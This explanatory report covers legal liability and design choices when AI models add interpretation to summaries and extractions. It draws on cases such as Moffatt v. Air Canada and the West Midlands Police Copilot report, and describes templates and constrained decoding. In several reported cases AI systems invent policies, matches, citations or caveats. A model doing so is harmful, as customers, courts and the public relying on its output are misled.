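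People who sell investment advice rather than trades generally have to register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Christopher Lowe to keep publishing investment newsletters after he lost his registration as an adviser, because the Act exempts genuine publications of general circulation and his newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary. A model that reads a client's holdings and comments on them would have trouble qualifying for that exemption, because its commentary is tailored to the client.

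British law makes a similar distinction. Advising someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment is a regulated activity, and doing it as a business without authorisation is generally an offence. Since 2018, the regulated activity has covered only personal recommendations for most authorised firms. A personal recommendation is one presented as suitable for the customer or based on the customer's circumstances.

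*Rubenstein v. HSBC* shows that a brief remark can make a firm liable. In 2005 a customer asked an HSBC adviser about the risk of an investment bond, and the adviser answered that the bank viewed the bond as the same as cash in an HSBC account. The customer invested £1.25 million and lost about £180,000 in the 2008 financial crisis. HSBC argued that it had only carried out the customer's instructions. The trial judge disagreed, reasoning that information becomes advice when it comes with a value judgment on its relevance to the customer's decision. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held the bank liable for the loss. The adviser's comparison with cash was an unsupported characterisation of the kind that models add to summaries, and HSBC, not the adviser, had to pay for the loss.

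Software vendors can give advice too. In *Re Market Wizard Systems* (1998), the High Court considered a company that sold a program generating signals to buy and sell share options. Users made their own trades. The judge held that the company was giving investment advice without authorisation and ordered it to close. The program had given customers a judgment about whether to buy or sell, with no authorised adviser in between.

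A separate set of rules covers misleading statements, whether or not they amount to advice. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms' communications with clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, forbids its members to make exaggerated or unwarranted claims, or to omit a material fact or qualification if the omission would make a communication misleading. A broker could break the rule on omissions by sending clients a note that describes the cap in the loan example as an absolute prohibition and doesn't mention that the lenders can lift it, even if every word in the note came from the agreement.

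Securities fraud is harder to prove, because it requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness. But a firm could not defend itself by saying that a model wrote the sentence. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The Court compared someone who only prepares a statement to a speechwriter. On that reasoning, a bank that issues a research note is the maker of every statement in it, including those a model drafted.

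Most of these rules protect customers and investors, so they usually don't cover a memo that stays inside a bank's credit department. If a false "close to default" in such a memo leads to a bad lending decision, the bank itself bears the loss.

### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

No professional checks a customer-service chatbot's answers before people read them, so the organisation that runs it is responsible for what it tells them. The leading case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

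Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page that stated the policy correctly.

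The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

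Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The decision is a limited precedent because it does not bind other courts, the tribunal found a duty of care without lengthy analysis, and Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Even so, Wong describes it in *Chatbots duty of care* as apparently the only authority directly on the point, and argues that the principles for human misstatements should apply equally to machines.

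English courts would probably reach a similar result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. The statement is not law, but judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the taskforce's position on false statements. A business probably represents that its website chatbot is authorised to speak for it, so a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. But someone who passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about its content, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

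The taskforce also suggests that carelessness would depend on whether the business designed, tested and deployed the chatbot with reasonable care, not on whether a particular sentence was careless. A company that never tested whether its chatbot adds conditions or exceptions to its policies would be in a weak position.

Human review can increase the risk of liability for defamation. That liability depends on who published the statement, and the taskforce considers a person more likely to count as a publisher if they manually reviewed the output. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the same of a person who deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Skipping the review therefore doesn't remove the risk, and for professionals it may itself be negligent.

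### Legal information and legal practice

Most US states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, though states define practice differently. Anyone can generally publish a statute or a blank form, but choosing the form or argument that fits a person's situation usually counts as practice. A chatbot that adds "you should file for an extension" to a description of court deadlines moves closer to practising law.

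A federal appeals court applied this distinction to software in *In re Reynoso* (2007), which concerned a customer without a lawyer who used a website to prepare a bankruptcy petition. Customers typed in their details, and the program determined where in the forms to put them, selected the exemptions that would protect the customer's property and added legal citations. Because the program did far more than copy out what customers had supplied, the court held that the vendor had practised law without a licence, and the vendor bore the penalties.

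Regulators can also act against a company over what it promises. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed without evidence that it could substitute for a human lawyer. The US Federal Trade Commission pursued the company for deceptive advertising, not for unlicensed practice of law. The commission's final order, in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

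In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to the complaint, a woman who had already settled a disability claim with the insurer used ChatGPT to challenge the settlement and draft many court filings. Nippon Life wants OpenAI to cover the cost of answering them. If the court accepted this theory, it would shift the cost of some additions from users to developers. However, the facts differ from those in *Reynoso* because OpenAI sells a general tool, not a legal document service.

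New York's Senate Bill S7263, as introduced, would similarly make the owner of a chatbot liable for substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law, medicine and other licensed professions. Notifying users that they are talking to a machine would not remove the liability.

In England and Wales, anyone may give general legal advice, but Parliament has reserved certain activities for authorised lawyers, such as conducting litigation and appearing in court. A chatbot's unrequested legal opinion is therefore more likely to raise a question of negligence there than of licensing.

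### Police and government reports

When a public body relies on a false report, the people affected are often neither its customers nor parties to a lawsuit. The best-documented case is that of West Midlands Police in autumn 2025.

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. On 16 October, after taking advice from the police, the city council's Safety Advisory Group decided to bar Maccabi's supporters. A police document of 23 October, written to support the decision, cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) traces the reference to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and cites evidence that its use was unauthorised.

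The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice gave the committee a wrong explanation. On 1 December he denied that the reference came from an AI search and attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. A letter later that month admitted the use of Copilot. The committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it intentionally, since nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. It still criticised "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because it had asked about AI five weeks before that hearing.

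The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it appeared a week later, but other AI output may have contributed. On 9 October the panel's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. The police commander replied by letter the next day with claims about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, including that people "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. Dutch police later denied much of this account. The committee found that an AI search had supplied some of the letter's information about the disorder, but did not identify which statements came from the search.

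Many of the other errors came from people. The table sets four statements by the force beside what the committee found.

| Statement by the police | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi Tel Aviv had played West Ham United | The match was fictitious, and the reference came from Copilot |
| 5,000 police officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption" |
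| Maccabi fans "attack community members, not rival fans" | There was evidence of a few incidents by a minority, but none that this was true of the fans as a whole |
| Jewish community groups had raised concerns about the match | Before the ban, the force had consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, but no local Jewish representatives |

In January 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS) concluded that "confirmation bias", a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes, had influenced the force's advice (Jacques, 2026, *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). The inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the advice, including the invented match (Kapoor and Pollard, 2026, *UK police admit 'mistakes' over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*). The force had exaggerated the trouble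 in Amsterdam and played down the danger to the visiting fans from people in Birmingham.

The Home Affairs Committee agreed with that judgment and found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information, including AI-generated material. Copilot supplied false material, and officers who already regarded the fans as unusually dangerous did not check it. A ban on Copilot would have kept the West Ham match out of the document, but it would not have removed the assumption about 5,000 officers or changed how the panel worked. The committee faulted the panel for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

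The supporters were affected first, since they could not attend. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired soon afterwards. On 19 January 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates possible misconduct by police, opened an inquiry into how officers had prepared the report, where the information came from and what checks were in place. The inquiry would include one senior officer and one staff member whom the force had referred over its use of AI (IOPC, 2026). The IOPC added Guildford's conduct the same day, after a separate referral. The committee criticised the force, not Microsoft, for the AI error.

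A government that buys a report can recover some of the cost from the supplier. Deloitte Australia had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review a welfare compliance system for the federal employment department. In 2025 an academic found that the published report cited works that did not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte, rather than OpenAI, refunded the final instalment of the contract. The department said that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

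According to Brinsa's account of findings by the US Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, a federal prosecutor's office filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. When the court ordered an explanation, the lawyer responsible said a draft had been filed by mistake and did not mention using AI. The original errors might have passed as carelessness, but the explanation was false, and the office found that the lawyer had intentionally breached the duty of candour. It referred the matter to the department's misconduct review unit.

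### When a developer or vendor may have to pay

The UK taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for harm from uses it could not foresee. A company that builds an application on such a model is more exposed to liability, because it may owe a duty of care if it knows the specific context in which customers will use its product. The case for such a duty is clearer for a tool sold to summarise witness statements than for a general chatbot that a police officer uses for the same task.

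That reasoning depends on what a vendor could foresee. Researchers have now repeatedly found that models add causes and drop qualifiers when summarising, so the vendor of a legal or financial summarising tool would struggle to call such an error unforeseeable. The same research weakens a professional's claim to have been surprised by the error.

Employers have less scope to deny liability. English law can make an employer vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, even if the employer was not at fault. Mishcon de Reya explains that this covers an employee's negligent use of an AI tool but not the tool's own errors, because a tool is not a person. Some organisations also owe duties that they cannot pass on to others, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The taskforce thinks such an organisation is likely to be liable when AI causes harm, even if it was not negligent to allow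 the use of AI.

An organisation that has paid a claimant may try to recover part of the money. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the example of a hospital trust that seeks a contribution from the developer of its AI tool. The trust would have to show that the developer was also legally responsible for the harm, which may be hard when the model's workings are opaque. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not relax the usual test of causation where several careless parties contributed to one harm. A claimant would then have to show only that each party's actions materially contributed to the damage.

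Slaughter and May point out that the contract between an AI provider and its customer will often allocate the risk, and that the harder questions arise where there is no contract. A contract could require the vendor to reimburse a law firm for losses, but that would not change what the firm's lawyer certified to the court.

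## Deciding how much interpretation a task allows

A deployer has to decide how much interpretation a task needs before writing a prompt or choosing a model. "Review this loan agreement" could mean finding a clause or judging whether the borrower is in trouble, and a model may do either. The decision also determines which statements count as extra interpretation.

### Six kinds of task

The table orders common tasks by how much the output depends on judgment.

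| Task | What the output may contain | Who may approve it | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a passage | The exact words and their location | A clerk, or software that compares the texts | Usually little, because the original shows the mistake |
| Extracting a value | The value, its unit and date, and every condition attached to it | A trained analyst or paralegal | A wrong figure in every calculation that uses it |
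| Summarising | The document's main points, stated no more strongly than in the original | Someone who has read the document | Readers act on an exaggerated point, or never learn of a missing one |
| Comparing documents | Differences on named points, where each document has the evidence | Someone who knows how each document defines its terms | A false trend or ranking built from correct figures |
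| Drawing a conclusion | A judgment, with the evidence and the standard applied | The person with authority to make that judgment | A wrong decision on a loan, a filing or an investigation |
| Advising | A recommendation to a particular person, with reasons and alternatives | A professional authorised to give it | A loss for the client and liability for the adviser |

Each task may include the ones above it, so a comparison can contain extracted figures, but an extract can't contain a conclusion. The costs are typical and don't always rise down the table. A wrong account number in a payment instruction can cost more than a poor summary, so even a simple task may need careful checking.

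The European Union's AI Act makes a related distinction for courts. Recital 61, which Corbo (2026) quotes in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, treats systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but excludes those that do purely ancillary work, such as removing names from judgments. The classification depends more on a task's purpose than on its name, so a summary could count as high-risk if it helps a judge research the facts.

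### The loan covenant at each level

For the loan covenant, copying means reproducing the clause with its section number. Extraction means listing the cap of 3.50, the quarterly test, the exception for lenders' consent and the reported ratio of 3.42. A summary of the whole agreement could cover the covenant in one sentence but would have to keep the exception.

"The ratio is 0.08 below the cap" is already a comparison, because the cap comes from the agreement and the ratio from the certificate. The subtraction is simple, but the result is meaningful only if both documents calculate earnings the same way.

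"The borrower complied with the covenant" is a conclusion that a credit officer should approve after checking the definitions and any consents. An analyst's extraction tool has no reason to give advice such as "The borrower should seek a waiver."

For the analyst's request, the specification can be short:

> Extract the leverage covenant from the loan agreement and the latest reported ratio from the quarterly certificate. Give the cap, how often the lenders test it, every exception or condition, the reported ratio and its date, with the clause or page for each. Quote the exceptions and conditions exactly. Do not calculate the remaining room under the cap, compare quarters, give causes, comment on compliance or default, or recommend anything. If the wording has more than one reasonable reading and the choice would change an item, quote it and give each reading. The analyst checks every item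 against the documents and refers questions about compliance to the credit officer.

The ban on calculating the remaining room is less restrictive than it may look, because an analyst who needs that figure can ask for it. The specification must then include the definition of earnings to use.

### When too little interpretation does harm

A ban on everything outside the source document would also remove material that legal experts choose to include in summaries. In *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025) observe that these experts rely heavily on outside knowledge to put a document's main entities in context. The researchers call accurate additions of this kind "factual hallucinations" and trained a model to produce them. On English and French legal documents, their method produced more of these additions and fewer false ones.

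The deployer can allow this context by supplying a second source, such as a company register or a set of statutes, and requiring the model to mark what comes from it. A reviewer can then check the additions like any other claim. Without that source, the reader can't tell accurate additions from false ones. The improvement also concerned entities, so it doesn't support adding causes or conclusions.

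Omission is more serious when the missing fact concerns someone's safety. Rickman's *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* measures whether models keep key facts when they summarise texts such as sentencing remarks and offending histories. Six small models from 2024 and 2025 kept 93 percent of the facts in shoplifting cases but only 84 percent in terrorism cases. GPT-4o mini fell from 93 to 72 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell only from 95 to 94.

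Rickman describes the terrorism summaries as about 40 percent as likely to include a given fact, but that figure is a ratio of odds. In terms of probability, they were about 91 percent as likely to include it.

These results don't show that strict instructions cause omissions, because the study compared models and types of case. Deciding which facts matter is itself interpretation, and here the models made that decision. A deployer can make it instead by listing the facts that every summary must include, such as previous convictions, weapons and threats to named people. No list will cover every danger, so whoever assesses the risk still needs the full text.

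The reader named in the prompt can also affect what a summary leaves out. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model wrote four summaries of each decision, one for a judge, one for each side's lawyer and one with no reader named. The summaries for lawyers included fewer of the facts than the other two. Three annotators with Swiss legal training reviewed ten cases and judged all of o1's summaries for defence lawyers favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its summaries for prosecutors.

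Some of this shift was requested, since the prompts told the model to set out arguments supporting the lawyer's client. The automated scores were also less clear than the annotators' judgments, with summaries for no stated reader favouring the defence slightly more than those written for defence lawyers. Both models are now old, but whatever the exact rates, a summary written for one side can end up in a file that others treat as neutral. The specification should therefore name the reader or state that there is none. Cho and colleagues also recommend checking a summary for omissions before it goes to the next step of an automated process.

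People without a lawyer may need an explanation of a document more than an extract from it. For example, a tenant facing eviction gains little from an exact copy of the notice. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites research by Chien and colleagues, who built two chatbots on Arizona law for people on low incomes, one for evictions and one for marijuana cases. They found that such tools can be useful to people who could not otherwise afford legal services.

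Explaining something at the tenant's request is a separate task, close to advice, rather than extra interpretation. The deployer has to set it up that way, with a suitable approver and within the legal limits on who may advise.

The explanation also has to include any doubt about the answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses the Interactive Tax Assistant, the US tax authority's automated tool. It uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and fits unusual circumstances into prepared categories. A taxpayer may rely on the answer and learn later that courts disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that people in such cases may need a short explanation of why the question could be answered either way.

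### Text with more than one reading

A model that picks one reading of an unclear text without saying so has interpreted it, even if it adds no new facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally choose.

Suppose a loan agreement says "unless the lenders consent" without specifying whether every lender must agree or only a majority. A model that writes "unless a majority of the lenders consents" has made a legal choice while appearing to restate the clause. A vague term, such as "material" in "a material fall in earnings", causes a different problem, because everyone may agree on what the word means and still disagree about whether a fall of 8 percent qualifies.

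Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a reading to be useful, and they exclude words that clearly have one correct sense in context. They are concerned about choices the user can't see. For example, in 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show the user that. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often models make such hidden choices.

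A deployer can find unclear wording before it causes a dispute by asking several readers to apply the text to specific cases. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) turn such readers' disagreement into a score. If *p* is the average share of readers who say that a rule permits a case, the score for that case is 4*p*(1 − *p*). The text's score is the average over all cases.

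Suppose ten readers decide whether the covenant lets a majority of lenders waive the cap. The score is 0 if they all give the same answer, 0.64 if eight say yes and two say no, and 1 if they split evenly. A reader who can't decide counts as half a yes, so the score is also 1 if all ten are undecided.

Language models can stand in for human readers, though the evidence is preliminary. Dong and colleagues compared simulated scores with people's disagreement in only one area, university rules on speech, and found that the two correlated. Simply asking a model to rate a text's ambiguity failed on a set of texts designed to mislead. The scores only rank texts judged by the same readers on the same cases, so there is no universal cut-off.

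Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a simpler check from content moderation, in which a system applies several paraphrases of a policy to the same case and sends the case to a person when the verdicts differ.

### Models as interpreters of legal words

Some judges and scholars want to use models to help settle what an unclear legal word means. American courts often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a word, and have traditionally relied on intuition and dictionaries.

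Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, proposed in 2024 that courts consider language models as well. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the parties disputed whether a policy covering liability from "landscaping" applied to the installation of an in-ground trampoline. The court decided the case without defining the word. As Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein recount in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, Newsom wrote separately that ChatGPT and Google's Bard both counted the trampoline as landscaping.

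Newsom argued that models learn from a vast amount of everyday language and are easy to consult. A judge can also publish the exact questions and answers, whereas judges rarely explain why they preferred one dictionary definition to another. Newsom acknowledged that models can hallucinate, that they may underrepresent some groups' speech and that litigants could manipulate them. Corbo repeats Newsom's example of ChatGPT being asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". It described a sled and left out a regional meaning, a knitted cap.

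In *United States v. Deleon*, later that year, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Judge Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but consistently defined it as requiring tangible force, and Newsom found this agreement encouraging. According to Greenberg Traurig's *'Sequel' Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), he still regarded models as a complement to other tools, not a replacement for them.

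Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2023) argues for using language models to interpret contracts. In one example, millions of dollars under a prenuptial agreement depended on how long the marriage had lasted. The agreement measured the marriage's length up to the filing for divorce, but the wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later. Given the clause, an OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 95 percent to the word "second" and less than 1 percent to "first".

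Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated these experiments and got different results. A later OpenAI model favoured "first" by more than two to one. When they rewrote the question as multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave option A a probability above 90 percent, whichever answer it contained. GPT-4o's answers depended less on the order of the options, but swapping the spouses' names roughly doubled its probability of committing to the second filing.

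They also asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's trampoline questions, and it answered that such work is not typically landscaping. Chance differences in how the model worded its definition affected its next answer. For example, the ratio of yes to no fell by about 30 percent if the definition included the phrase "ordinary meaning".

They also object that even a perfectly consistent model's answers may not measure how people understand a word, and that a persuasive explanation for an answer doesn't prove that legal reasoning produced it.

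Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, compared models with people directly. They put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models in nine phrasings each. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings. That figure understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, which gave the same judgment under at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. One of the phrasings also contained a double negative, which people find hard too.

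GPT-4 matched the majority of people 83 percent of the time with its best phrasing and a cut-off fitted to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time. In one scenario, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured cover for "escape of water", but only 17 percent of people agreed.

All of these models are much less capable than current ones. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones and that their answers correlate to some extent with human judgments, but that they can still give implausible answers. The reliability objection is therefore weaker, but it still applies.

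The proponents also have evidence that models can apply law consistently. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, while sympathy swayed the judges. Tests on many other models mostly gave the same result. However, the materials included a precedent on the disputed point, so the experiment is better evidence of how models apply a given rule than of how they find the meaning of an undefined word.

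For a deployer, the most important objection is that, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, asking a model for the meaning of "landscaping" assumes that there is one correct answer. Even a perfectly reliable model could omit the reading that the other side relies on. In an insurance dispute, that omission can change who wins, because courts read an ambiguous policy term in favour of the insured (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). A policyholder may therefore need only to show that a second reasonable reading exists.

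### When to show both readings

A system should first check the document's definitions and any ruling or instruction that settles which reading applies. If one does, the system should use that reading and cite its source. Otherwise, the system must show both readings if the text reasonably supports each of them and the choice between them would change the answer or what someone does next.

The output should quote the unclear words, state every reasonable reading and its consequence, and name the person who decides. It should not rank the readings unless the task allows conclusions. For a vague term, it should list the facts on each side.

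If a model's answer changes when a question is paraphrased, that is a reason to check the text for a second reading, though the change may only reflect a weakness in the model. Identical answers don't prove that the text is clear, because a model can make the same unstated interpretation every time. A lawyer should list in advance the known readings of terms that often lead to disputes, such as consent, default and material change.

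In the loan example, the analyst's question determines whether the unclear phrase matters. If the analyst asks whether 3.42 is below the cap, the system can answer yes without discussing consent. If the analyst asks who can lift the cap, the system has to say that it could be either every lender or a majority, and refer the choice to the bank's lawyer.

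## Restricting output with instructions and templates

A deployer can enforce a limit on interpretation in several ways. The weakest is an instruction in the prompt, and a form with fixed fields is stronger. Constrained decoding is stronger still because it blocks every token that would break the form at each step of generation. In the strictest method, the model only identifies the passages to quote, and ordinary software copies them.

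### Instructions

OpenAI's May 2024 document on how its models should behave, reposted as *0509 model spec*, describes a setting called "interactive". When the setting is off, the model should drop its talkative style and "avoid including anything outside the requested content". In a later version, OpenAI (2025) ranks the instructions a model receives. Platform rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Developers' instructions rank above users', so a deployer should put a ban on additions in the developer instructions rather than leave it to each user.

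These documents describe intended behaviour, not measured behaviour. Anthropic, which calls its document a constitution, warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

Recent models still add material that is not in the source. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-6 Astra rewrote a paragraph from a research paper. The model changed a statement that models trained on a flawed dataset learn to invent facts, writing instead that such training "may encourage" unsupported text. It also added that the flaws alone "do not establish this causal effect". That caveat may be sensible, but it was not in the original. A ban on additions should therefore cover doubts as well as causal claims.

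The best evidence is for instructions that ban a specific kind of inference. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models social media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. Any description of people's opinions was therefore invented. Telling the models not to infer sentiment, and to say when there was no reaction data, cut the rate of invention in free text from 39 to 4 percent.

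General or elaborate instructions have worked less well. The summarising experiments above showed that simply asking for accuracy can backfire. A pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), found that a slightly more complex prompt made summaries less similar in meaning to the abstracts they summarised, although similarity is only a rough guide to whether the source supports a summary.

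Models usually obey bans on particular words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had them describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. Even with reasoning switched off, 72 percent of descriptions complied, compared with 25 to 34 percent without the ban. But a model told not to write "because" can still suggest a cause with a phrase like "following the spring acquisition".

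Instructions can also fail when they conflict. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on sets of rules that no text could satisfy. When concrete requirements conflicted with abstract prohibitions, the models followed the requirements, but in other conflicts they followed the prohibitions. The rules covered things like forbidden letters, so the result applies only loosely to legal or financial work. It is still a reason not to ask for "a useful analysis" and forbid interpretation in the same prompt.

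### Templates

A template replaces a free-form answer with named fields. Developers define it in a schema, which lists each field's name, type and meaning. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) compares a schema to the coding sheet that researchers use to record data consistently. In its example, a maintenance report records that a motor overheated but gives no cause, so the model should enter the cause as unknown rather than assume that the cooling system failed.

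The choice of fields can limit interpretation or require it. If a form has no field for causes, the model has nowhere to write "because of the spring acquisition". But a field called "risk level" with the options low, medium and high requires a credit opinion, and a yes-or-no field called "in compliance" makes the model draw a legal conclusion instead of extracting information. The deployer should check every field against the task's specification.

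Limiting a field to a closed list of values prevents the model from adding its own adjectives. If the test frequency can only be monthly, quarterly, yearly, other or not stated, the model can't call the tests "regular" or "strict". A verbatim quotation beside each value lets a reviewer compare the two without searching the document, though someone still has to judge whether the quotation supports the value.

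The form should have no free-text field for comments, such as "notes", "summary" or "reasoning". The model can use one to add any characterisation that the other fields exclude, and readers may give those comments more weight than the values elsewhere in the form.

Language models do not always follow a template given in a prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) produced the requested format 55.7 percent of the time when given only a prompt instruction, and 92.2 percent of the time with constrained decoding.

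### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. Simple forms need only a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, for example, uses the pattern [A-Z]{4} to define an answer of exactly four capital letters. If the model has written "NR", two letters are still missing, so the software blocks spaces, hyphens and an early end to the answer.

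At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, which is called masking. It then renormalises the rest, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1 again:

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose the model is filling in how often the lenders test the covenant, and only three tokens have more than a negligible probability. The numbers are invented.

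| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the form | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| quarterly | 0.54 | Yes | 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.90 |
| yearly | 0.06 | Yes | 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10 |
| regularly | 0.40 | No | 0 |

The model then picks one of the allowed tokens, and the software repeats the process for the next token. The constraint does not check the loan agreement. "Quarterly" remains nine times as likely as "yearly" because that was the ratio in the model's own estimates.

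*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer, provided that the answer fits the form and that the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because the software divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by a number no greater than 1. The proof does not apply if the form excludes the correct answer. For example, if an agreement sets one cap for this year and a lower one for next year, a form that accepts a single number cannot record both caps.

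The proof also does not rule out a different problem, which is that masking can increase wrong answers more than correct ones. Lee and colleagues point out that masking checks only one token ahead. Suppose a model starts a wrong answer 60 percent of the time but completes it in a valid form in only 10 percent of those cases. It starts the correct answer 40 percent of the time and completes it in a valid form in 90 percent of those cases.

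| Output | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in a valid form | 36 percent | 40 percent |
| Wrong answer in a valid form | 6 percent | 60 percent |
| Invalid form | 58 percent | 0 |

Accuracy has risen by four points, but most of the visible failures have become false entries that look like correct ones. In a court filing or a credit file, the gain in accuracy may not justify errors that are harder to detect.

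### Copying text instead of generating it

A model can make mistakes even when only copying text. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested exact copying from contracts, scientific articles, code and random character sequences. Models sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative or continued past the end of the requested passage. In a contract, either error can change the meaning of a clause.

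The simplest way to prevent misquotation is to have the model return passage numbers instead of text. Software first divides the document into numbered passages, then inserts the original text for each number the model returns. Constrained decoding prevents the model from returning a number that doesn't exist, so every quotation is real and exact, though the model may still choose the wrong passage.

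*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) notes that numbering sentences doesn't work when the required extract is shorter than a sentence or crosses a sentence boundary. It instead lets the model copy the words, then uses software to find the closest match in the source. Contracts can have very long sentences, so a deployer may prefer to number each sub-clause. The inserted passage should be long enough to include any "unless" or "except".

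Copy-based decoding changes how the model chooses words. Zhang and colleagues built an add-on called CopyGen that controls when the model starts copying, how far it goes and when it stops. Across three small models, CopyGen raised the rate of exact matches by an average of about 35 percent relative to the original rate.

For longer legal answers that mix quotation and explanation, T.Y.S.S, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, developed a gentler method. At each step, it compares the model's internal state with the states that the model had while reading the source. The closest matches show which source words might come next, and their similarity determines each word's copying probability. The method then mixes this with the model's own estimate:

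final probability = λ × model's probability + (1 − λ) × copying probability

The weight λ depends on the model's confidence. λ is 1 when the model gives one token all the probability and falls to about 0.37 when every token is equally likely. If λ is 0.8, a token with a probability of 0.5 from the model and 0.9 from copying gets a combined probability of (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.58.

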